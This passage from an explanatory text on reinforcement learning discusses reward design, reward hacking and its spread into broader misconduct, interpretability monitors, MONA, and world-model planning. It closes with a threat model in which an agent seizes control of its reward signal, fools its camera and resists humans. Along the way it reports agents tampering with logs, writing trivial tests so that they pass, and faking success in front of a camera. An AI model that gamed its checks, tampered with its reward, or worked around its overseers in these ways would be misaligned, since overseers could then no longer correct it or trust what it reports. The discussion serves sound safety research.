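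A change of subject alone doesn't seem to stop a lesson from spreading. Honesty about health carried over to code, perhaps because in the texts that models learn from, people who are honest about medicine are usually honest about other things too. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic's chat training didn't carry over to agents. The OpenAI experiment rewarded specific traits in deliberately difficult situations, which may have made the lesson clearer, but no experiment here directly compares the two kinds of training.

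Anthropic's two studies of reward hacking are the hardest to reconcile, since hacking led to wider misconduct in 2025 and mostly didn't in 2026. The earlier model had been trained on text about reward hacks and had hints about them in its prompt. Hacker Opus was a version of a commercial model, presumably with much more safety training. Its tasks also all had graders, so "cheat when graded" described everything that training had rewarded, much as "go right" did in CoinRun. Training on a mixture of graded and ungraded misconduct would help to test that explanation. For now, it is safer to assume that learned cheating can spread, to a degree that depends on details developers can't yet predict.

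### Looking inside the model

Developers can't tell these cases apart during training from outputs alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that a well-intentioned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching, and that punishing misconduct may only teach the reward-seeking model what the grader punishes. The behaviourists had the same problem. Chomsky complained that Skinner could explain a remark only after hearing it, and his complaint also applies to a developer who sees only a model's answers. Unlike Skinner, AI researchers can record every number in a neural network while it runs and change any of them.

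Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed in their malicious models. This is a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then increased each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that best controlled malicious behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made a normal model malicious, and lowering it made a malicious model behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

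In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models. Bad training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant role. They also searched a million web documents for text related to the features that mattered, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Raising a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had behaved well. These findings support the idea that bad training brings out a character the model had already learned from its training text.

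Developers can also use such features as a warning. In some of OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona became more active before the sampled answers showed any misalignment. Anthropic monitors internal activity for awareness of graders, and Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor found this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, so a monitor like this can show developers where to look but can't establish what the model has learned.

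## Designing better rewards

When a program learns the wrong thing from its reward, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. The reward is usually a tiny part of the program, but it largely determines what the program learns to do. If DeepMind had swapped AlphaGo Zero's rewards for winning and losing, the same code would have become as good at losing Go as it did at winning.

### Shaping

Skinner trained his pigeons by successive approximations, a method psychologists call shaping. He first rewarded a crude version of the skill, and once the bird managed that reliably, he fed it only for something closer to what he wanted. In reinforcement learning, shaping usually means adding bonuses that guide an agent towards a distant reward. Unlike Skinner's early rewards, these bonuses normally stay in place throughout training. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), constantly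 adjusting rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but probably doesn't suit robots. A robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring may collect more reward by touching the ball than by scoring.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and collected the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

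A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row, followed by a goal. The step into the goal earns a reward of 100 and every other move earns −1, so walking straight there from the first position earns 97. Suppose each forward step between the four positions also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect unlimited reward by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

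Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus never changes which policy is best. If γ is 1, the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so a closed loop from A through B and C back to A earns nothing extra:

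[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2, the same as without a bonus. The bonuses on every route from the first position to the goal total 9, so the ranking of routes stays the same. If γ is below 1, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, provided the potential is 0 wherever the trial ends. Ng and his colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

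The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy, because the agent then has to look only one step ahead. However, a designer who already knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for Q-learning and similar methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. If those starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a humanoid robot, these bonuses barely sped up learning, although their size needed less careful tuning than that of ordinary bonuses.

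Step-level rewards that score the change in a language model's chance of success have the same form, with that chance as Φ. But shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If deleting a test is the surest way to make a program pass its tests, shaping doesn't change that.

### Drives and curiosity

Animals are born with rewards for much more than food. An animal rewarded only for having surviving grandchildren would learn nothing in time to use it, so animals evolved more immediate rewards, such as the relief of getting warm and the pleasure of play.

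In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated fitness, which measures how well an agent's life went, from reward, which the agent learns from. They tried many reward functions on simulated agents and kept whichever led to the highest fitness. In one experiment, fitness counted only the food an agent ate, and the closed boxes where food appeared stayed empty until halfway through its life. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for opening boxes. The agent therefore learned to open them before they held food, even though doing so seemed useless at the time.

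A reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better than an exact copy would, at least when the learner has limited time. Such a reward is hard to find. Singh and his colleagues could run a simulated life many times, but for a large language model each trial would be an expensive training run. Drives can also stop being useful when conditions change, as the human taste for sugar has in places where sugar is cheap.

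Programmers have copied curiosity more often than any other drive. A curious agent predicts what it will see next and gets a reward equal to its prediction error, so it seeks out places it doesn't yet understand. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity, and it learned to cross about 30% of the first level. The following year, OpenAI researchers used a related bonus to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so far apart that earlier agents had rarely found any.

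An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck on anything unpredictable. When Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change channels at random, the agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions would avoid this, since it can't get better at predicting noise, but improvement is harder to measure than prediction error.

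### Mice that wait and agents that don't

Fear also affects how mice approach a task. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared mice with a trained agent. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it got close. In a simulated copy, the agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an air blast. The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%, but the mice were more cautious. About 70% of their routes hugged the walls, and they often waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot. The agent went almost straight to the goal, passing dangerously close to the robot to save a few steps.

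Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of any instinct for self-preservation, with agents risking "death" for small gains. A simpler explanation is that the reward made the risk worth taking. The agent took about 7 steps per run and the mice about 14. If γ is 0.97 and a capture comes about as late as an arrival would have, the fast route is worth (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.97⁷ = 0.48 and the careful one (0.86 − 0.14) × 0.97¹⁴ = 0.47. If the penalty for capture were 200 instead of 1, the careful route would be much better. The researchers made the reward and the penalty equal in size because a drink and a puff of air are both mild, but the mice's fear evolved among predators that kill.

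The team made two changes to the agent. The first altered the stored experiences from which it learned. They multiplied the penalties in its bad experiences by 200, and found that early learning went best when such experiences made up half of each training batch. The agent then explored more widely and followed walls more, but it still didn't wait. The second change lowered the value of uncertain situations. Write Q for the value of taking a particular action in a state. The agent then adjusted its estimates towards

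r + γ[Q(next state, chosen action) − α × variance of Q across all actions]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. When the robot comes into view, one move may lead to safety and another to capture, so the values spread out and the penalty jumps. The agent learns to avoid getting into such positions.

| | Mice | Original agent | Agent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
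| Average steps per run | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |
| Overlap with places the mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The overlap measures only whether mice and agents both went to a place, and the changed agent still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. It also became too timid or too rash when α was set badly. The researchers could judge the right amount of caution by comparing the agent with mice, but most tasks have no such example to copy. Knowledge of danger from text didn't produce caution either. In a small number of runs, ChatGPT-4 controlled the simulated mouse and headed straight in, while writing that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal".

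### Inferring what people want

Nobody could write down every drive a household robot would need. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program analyses how people act and searches for a reward that would make their behaviour the best choice. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this approach in a simulator to copy several styles of driving, including one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. Each style took about two minutes of demonstration.

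Behaviour is always compatible with more than one reward. A reward of 0 for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. The shaping theorem gives endless other examples, because adding a potential-based bonus changes the reward but not the best policy. An observer can't detect the bonus from an expert's behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless because the best policy is the same either way. Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. For example, an observer who saw only CoinRun's training levels couldn't have told whether the player was trying to reach the coin or the wall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a general way to work out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves, and explains why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces it.

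People also make mistakes. A chess player who loses may have blundered or wanted to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't separate someone's goals from their errors using behaviour alone, even if the observer prefers simpler explanations.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2016 that a machine should stay unsure what its reward is. In their proposal, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine get the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average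 if the owner allows the action only when it is good.

If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to ignore her once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that is certain of the answer gains nothing by waiting, which is dangerous if it is wrong. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told the design, and it reduced the number of actions people needed. But assistance games remain mostly a research topic, and language model developers have relied on a cruder method.

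### Reward models

People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two results they prefer. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. They trained a reward model to give each result a score, using this formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If A leads by 1 and the judge picks A, the correction is proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the judge picks B, it is proportional to 0 − 0.73 = −0.73. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, less expected outcomes produce larger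 corrections.

Reward models made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using a reward model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

However, a reward model learns what looks good to the judges. In the 2017 work, one robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The scores also reflect how often people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. If 73 people slightly prefer a breezy answer and following it would harm the other 27, the breezy answer still scores higher. Gao's experiments showed that even a good reward model becomes less reliable when a policy is optimised hard against it.

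### Written principles and rubrics

Comparisons don't record why the judges preferred one answer to another. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, starts from written principles instead. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and was trained on the rewritten versions. It then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but an AI judge made all the comparisons for harmfulness. Anthropic reported that the resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human labels, and that it explained its objections to bad requests, whereas earlier models had tended to avoid answering.

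Outsiders can read and dispute a principle, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. But a principle such as "be honest and kind" leaves most of the decision to the judge, especially when honesty and kindness conflict. A rubric leaves less to the judge because it is a checklist for a single question, with points for each item. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging emergency care, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language, and subtract 4 for recommending a drug without knowing the patient's history. An answer that only urges emergency care in plain language would get 6 of the 8 available points, or 0.75.

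Rubrics extend automatic scoring to subjects without an answer key. They also help GRPO, since eight imperfect answers will usually get different scores, and the model can learn from the differences. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI reported that rubric rewards led to scores up to about 30% higher on a test of medical conversations than rewards based on a judge's overall mark for each answer.

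Writing the criteria takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, the medical test, OpenAI had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 of them. Anything the doctors forget doesn't affect the score, so a model can meet every criterion and still give bad advice. A line telling the user to see a doctor may earn points even where it doesn't belong. The judge is still a language model, with the blind spots that Karpathy described.

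### Limiting what the model can optimise

Some researchers accept that the reward will have faults and try to limit how far a model can exploit them during training. Inoculation prompting does this by changing what the model learns from a reward hack. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another method in 2025, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which stops a model from learning plans that increase its reward only over several steps.

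In one experiment on MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for what happens in the second, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. If a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time, for example, writing thorough tests earns an average reward of 0.6, while writing trivial ones earns 1. Under MONA, the later result doesn't affect the reward for the first step. Instead, an overseer reads the tests and scores how useful they look for the whole task, perhaps 0.9 for the thorough set and 0.1 for the trivial one, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

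With MONA, the overseer plans ahead instead of the agent. Skinner's pigeons learned in much the same way, since the bird did whatever currently earned grain and only Skinner knew that the pecks were leading to a tune. But the agent won't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of its first step. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the changes to the model's weights. They noticed that in an honest training run the weights kept moving in much the same direction, while in a run that led to hacking the direction shifted more. They therefore trained a model briefly on worked examples from clean data and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only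 the part of each update that lay along those trusted directions. In two dimensions, with east as the only trusted direction, an update of 3 east and 4 north would become 3 east. (The full method also gives more weight to the stronger directions.)

They tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

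| Training method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole almost all the time within about 50 steps. Two existing methods for stabilizing training delayed the collapse, but true reward under both also fell to 0 by the end of the second pass. The trusted directions prevented the collapse without raising the peak much. With five or ten of them, the model avoided the collapse for about 200 steps, so the paper claims only a delay. It describes the study as preliminary, and the experiments cover one small model and one kind of loophole. The method also needs clean examples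 of the task, and allowing fewer directions limits how much the model can learn beyond those examples.

### The "Era of Experience" dispute

Overseers, judges and rubrics all restrict a system to what people can recognise as good. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, consider this the main obstacle to further progress. They argue that when a person rates an agent's advice before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater underestimates. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which found moves that expert players had undervalued.

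"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes basing rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can still provide feedback. Someone who says a cake was tasty after eating it is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

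Silver and Sutton recognise that an agent pursuing a single measurement wouldn't do whatever its users want, so they suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, which keeps rewarding the agent between reports. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning and correct a reward that had gone wrong.

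Flattery distorts measurements less easily than it distorts people's ratings, but measurements are still proxies. For example, a beta blocker lowers resting heart rate without improving fitness. A user who noticed this might report it in their feedback.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in April 2025 that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future systems will probably learn mostly from experience, but he objects to their proposed rewards. A very capable agent rewarded for a user's fitness might do best by forcing the user to exercise, and he expects something similarly bad from every other measurement on their list. A clever way of choosing among the available rewards doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

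Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that users can correct the reward as they go. Byrnes accepts that this works today, when programmers see an agent misbehave, change the reward and try again. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to work around the correction, for instance by hiding its intentions. Rewarding the agent only for short-term results would reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Their essay welcomes plans that are effective but beyond human understanding. Byrnes notes that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind developed MONA to prevent such plans.

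The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it. The falling rates of cheating in some recent models suggest that people can correct faults that show up in tests. The agents that tried to tamper with logs during the attack on Hugging Face suggest that agents can already act on the systems that judge them. Neither case involved the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, which would learn nearly all its behaviour from reward. He is less worried about present language models because they take most of their habits from human text.

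Byrnes has no solution, but he calls for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, with much work on how the brain learns from rewards and little on the innate drives that produce them. Some of those drives make people care about others and want to follow social norms. If researchers understood how they work, they might be able to build something similar into a machine.

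He thinks a solution exists because some people are both very capable and kind, and he believes human brains learn by a form of reinforcement learning. But those people also had bodies and grew up among other people in a culture, and others with much the same inborn drives turned out cruel. Copying the drives might therefore not be enough without also copying some of the upbringing.

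## Planning with a learned model of the world

A better reward changes which actions a system repeats, but animals sometimes also work out what an action will lead to before they take it. Psychologists had evidence of this in rats by 1930, and AI researchers now build systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions and use the predictions to plan.

### Rats that learned without food

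Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, at the University of California, ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns as the days passed. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, after a single reward, it made about as few errors as the first group. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman thought the rats had built a map of the maze while they wandered, but had no use for it until there was food.

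Temporal-difference learning has trouble explaining this result. If there is never any food, every error is 0, and after ten days every junction still has a value of 0. The first meal then raises the value of the last junction only. Eligibility traces would spread the credit over the whole route, including the wrong turns. Those who held that learning depends on reward replied that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself, which may be why the unfed rats improved at all. That small reward explains the sudden improvement less well, unless food also makes a rat try harder to use what it has learned.

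Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson produced cleaner evidence at Cambridge in 1981. Their rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with no lever in the cage, the experimenters made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, until those rats refused to eat them. When the lever was available again, those rats pressed it less than the others did. It delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from tasting them again. Psychologists call this procedure devaluation.

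A model-free learner, which chooses from stored values, would fail the test. Suppose it has stored a value of 1 for pressing the lever. It fell ill when it wasn't pressing, so the illness did not change this value. It has to press the lever and get the unwanted pellet several times to bring the value down. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a pellet now worth 0, the first three presses lower it to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34. Barto describes trial-and-error learning as "memoized search" because it saves the results of earlier searches to avoid repeating them. A saved result goes out of date when something it depended on changes. The rats evidently combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets make them sick.

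Rats also fail the devaluation test after enough practice. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The effect may not carry over reliably to people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to create such habits in volunteers through extra practice.

### How a system plans

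Model-based reinforcement learning replaces the stored values, or supplements them, with a model of the environment. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The agent acts and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. It trains a model to predict the reward and the next state from the present state and action.
3. It runs possible sequences of actions through the model and adds up the predicted rewards.
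4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, corrects the model if the prediction was wrong, and plans again.

In the maze with two junctions, the model would record that turning right at A leads to B and that turning left at B gives food worth 1. If the rat stops wanting the food, only the second fact changes. The next time the rat plans, it can apply Bellman's calculation to its learned model and find that the right turn at A is now worth 0, without running the maze again.

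Planning takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ten-step sequences. Mistakes also build up, since a model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time gets a 50-step forecast entirely right only 36% of the time. Most planners therefore look a limited distance ahead and use a learned estimate of the value of everything after that.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both kinds of control and uses whichever has the more certain estimates. Early on, planning is more reliable because each new observation improves many predictions at once. After long practice, the stored values are accurate, while planning still accumulates errors over a long calculation, so habit controls the choice. This explains the difference between 100 pellets and 500. It also fits experiments in which rats with damage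 to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, never formed the habit, while rats with damage to part of the frontal cortex behaved habitually from early on.

Model-free learning and planning are less cleanly divided than the theory suggests. In 2011 Daw and colleagues had people make a choice that usually led to one screen and occasionally to another, where a second choice might win money. After a win that follows an unusual transition, a model-free learner repeats its first choice, while a planner switches because the other choice usually leads to the winning screen. People did some of both, and the prediction errors in their brain scans reflected planning as well as stored values. The rule of repeating what was rewarded therefore leaves out part of what even a rat does, which is a difficulty for the mismatch claim.

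### Dyna, MuZero and Dreamer

Sutton combined the two approaches around 1990 in a design called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its values as usual and adds the step to its model. It then takes several imaginary steps in the model and updates its values from those too. In a maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent without imaginary steps needed about 25 runs to find the shortest route. With 5 imaginary steps for each real one it needed about 5 runs, and with 50 it needed 3. Few real tasks can be modelled as easily as this maze, which never changes, so a single visit to a square is enough to model it perfectly.

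DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned a model for much harder tasks. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had to learn what its moves would lead to. Its model predicts only what planning requires, namely the coming reward, the value of the position and the moves worth considering, without reproducing the board or the screen. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned Atari games. In 2021 a successor called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each. It came close to the scores of DeepMind's original Atari program, which had used about 500 times as much play.

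Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner developed with colleagues, mostly practises inside its model. It compresses each image into a short code, learns to predict the next code and reward, and trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences. A version published in *Nature* in April 2025 was the first program to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Later that year, Dreamer 4 found them without playing the game during training. It learned a model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised inside the model. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, but each attempt can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

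World models have also begun to work outside games. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced that August, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. In February 2026 the driverless car company Waymo announced a driving simulator, based on Genie 3, that can generate events too rare to record on the road, such as a tornado. V-JEPA 2 is better evidence that a model can be accurate enough to plan with, because the robots had to act on its predictions, while a model can generate convincing pictures without being that accurate.

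### Oak Lab

Sutton thinks that work on planning with learned models has hardly begun. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he concedes that someone could probably find a counterexample. MuZero is a counterexample because it plans with a model it has learned. His colleague Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

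The two men left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance. They conclude that an agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates. Javed accepts that practice in simulators is useful, but wants agents to build their own simulators. He says a driverless-car simulator built by engineers improves only when the engineers notice a mistake.

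The plan follows a design that Sutton presented in *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 talk. An agent would identify a useful feature, such as being at a door, and make reaching one a goal. It would learn a routine for getting there, learn to predict where the routine ends up, and then plan with the whole routine as a single step. A journey of thousands of small movements could then be planned in perhaps ten steps, so long-range planning would take much less computation.

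The system has to do all this without new lessons destroying old ones. Oak Lab tries to prevent this by giving every weight in the network its own learning rate. Roughly, a weight's rate rises if successive corrections push the weight in the same direction, and falls if they cancel out, as they do when an input is only noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in the lab's own tests, its algorithm NetworkIDBD learned a real pattern while noise overwhelmed the standard method. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) found a similar benefit from adjustable rates in a small linear system, on a benchmark modelled on operant conditioning. The concern extends beyond the lab. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after release, cites evidence that two widely used training algorithms adapt their rates poorly even in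 a simple continual task.

Sutton also relies on continual backprop, which keeps adding new random units to a network. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, he and colleagues trained ordinary networks to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, while networks trained with continual backprop kept learning well. The experiment tested whether a network could still learn new things, not whether it remembered old ones, so Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" goes further than this evidence.

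There are no results yet for the complete system. Sutton says he hopes to have much better continual learning "in the next couple years". According to the blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk, he described progress on the system's parts as ranging from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology and expects it to take five to ten years. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumes, it would improve tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten.

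### Do language models already have a world model?

Sutton argues that language models predict what people would say, not what would happen, but predicting text well may require a model of whatever the text describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board state, the network predicted moves legal in that state, so it had apparently built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

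In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result with a network trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network gave valid routes almost every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, though a driver with an accurate map could have found a detour.

Researchers at DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals, each taking many steps, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In principle, others can extract this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment, and an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. The result still undermines a sharp division between language models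 and planners, since a language model that could handle enough long tasks would need a model of the world however it was trained.

The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Language models represent some facts about how things work, and people use them to predict the results of an agent's actions. Whether those predictions are good enough for planning depends on how far a task departs from the training data, as the closed streets did. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that larger chatbots will overcome this limitation and, as The Next Web reports, has bet $1 billion on world models instead.

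### Checking plans before the agent acts

When an agent plans, its designers can examine each plan before any harm is done and reject it if the predicted result is bad, even if it would earn a high reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that designers can penalise an agent for planning to replace its reward function, even though they couldn't use that function to correct the agent after the replacement.

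Designers can also change how the agent scores its plans. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend that an agent judge every predicted future by its present reward function. Suppose a cleaning robot considers rewriting its reward function so that dirty floors score 100. The plan would score 100 under the rewritten function but 0 under the present one, because the floors would still be dirty.

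The robot can then cover its camera with a picture of a clean floor. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed scoring the state of the world in the agent's model instead of what its sensors report. Covering the camera doesn't clean the floor, so the robot would gain nothing by it. This approach is difficult because someone has to find "clean floor" in a model that the agent learned for itself. In Dreamer, a decoder can turn the internal codes back into pictures, but MuZero's internal states need not correspond to anything people would recognise.

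A planner also tends to choose plans that its model overrates. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model misjudges each by a random amount, typically about 1 point, the plan that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2 points. This is Goodhart's law applied to predictions, and the overestimate grows as the agent considers more plans. Inspecting the predicted consequences doesn't help if the prediction is wrong.

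### Would a planner take control of its reward?

*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations, includes a grid with one square where an agent can alter its own sensors. The sensors then report a reward of about 10¹⁶ at every step, far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. An agent that plans to maximise the reward it receives should go to that square as soon as it understands what it does.

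Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent in the real world would do something similar. They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past rewards whether its goal is a high number on the box or a high number in the camera, because the two have always matched. It could find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Their argument has six premises, and people can reasonably doubt each of them:

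| Premise | Ground for doubt |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment and the source of its reward | It may never treat reward as a goal |
| It plans rationally, and understands what it could gain by learning more | Trained systems often act from habit |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal | Pretraining on human text might supply such a bias |
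| Testing the two hypotheses costs little | People may notice the test and switch the agent off |
| With enough ways to act, some plan for taking lasting control of the reward probably exists | Designers can restrict what the agent can do |
| An advanced agent can probably beat people who try to stop it | People would have other machines on their side |

If all six hold, the agent tests the camera, discovers that the signal is what matters, and takes control of it. It can then always make its control slightly more secure by using more energy and materials, which people also need. Cohen and Hutter wrote in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

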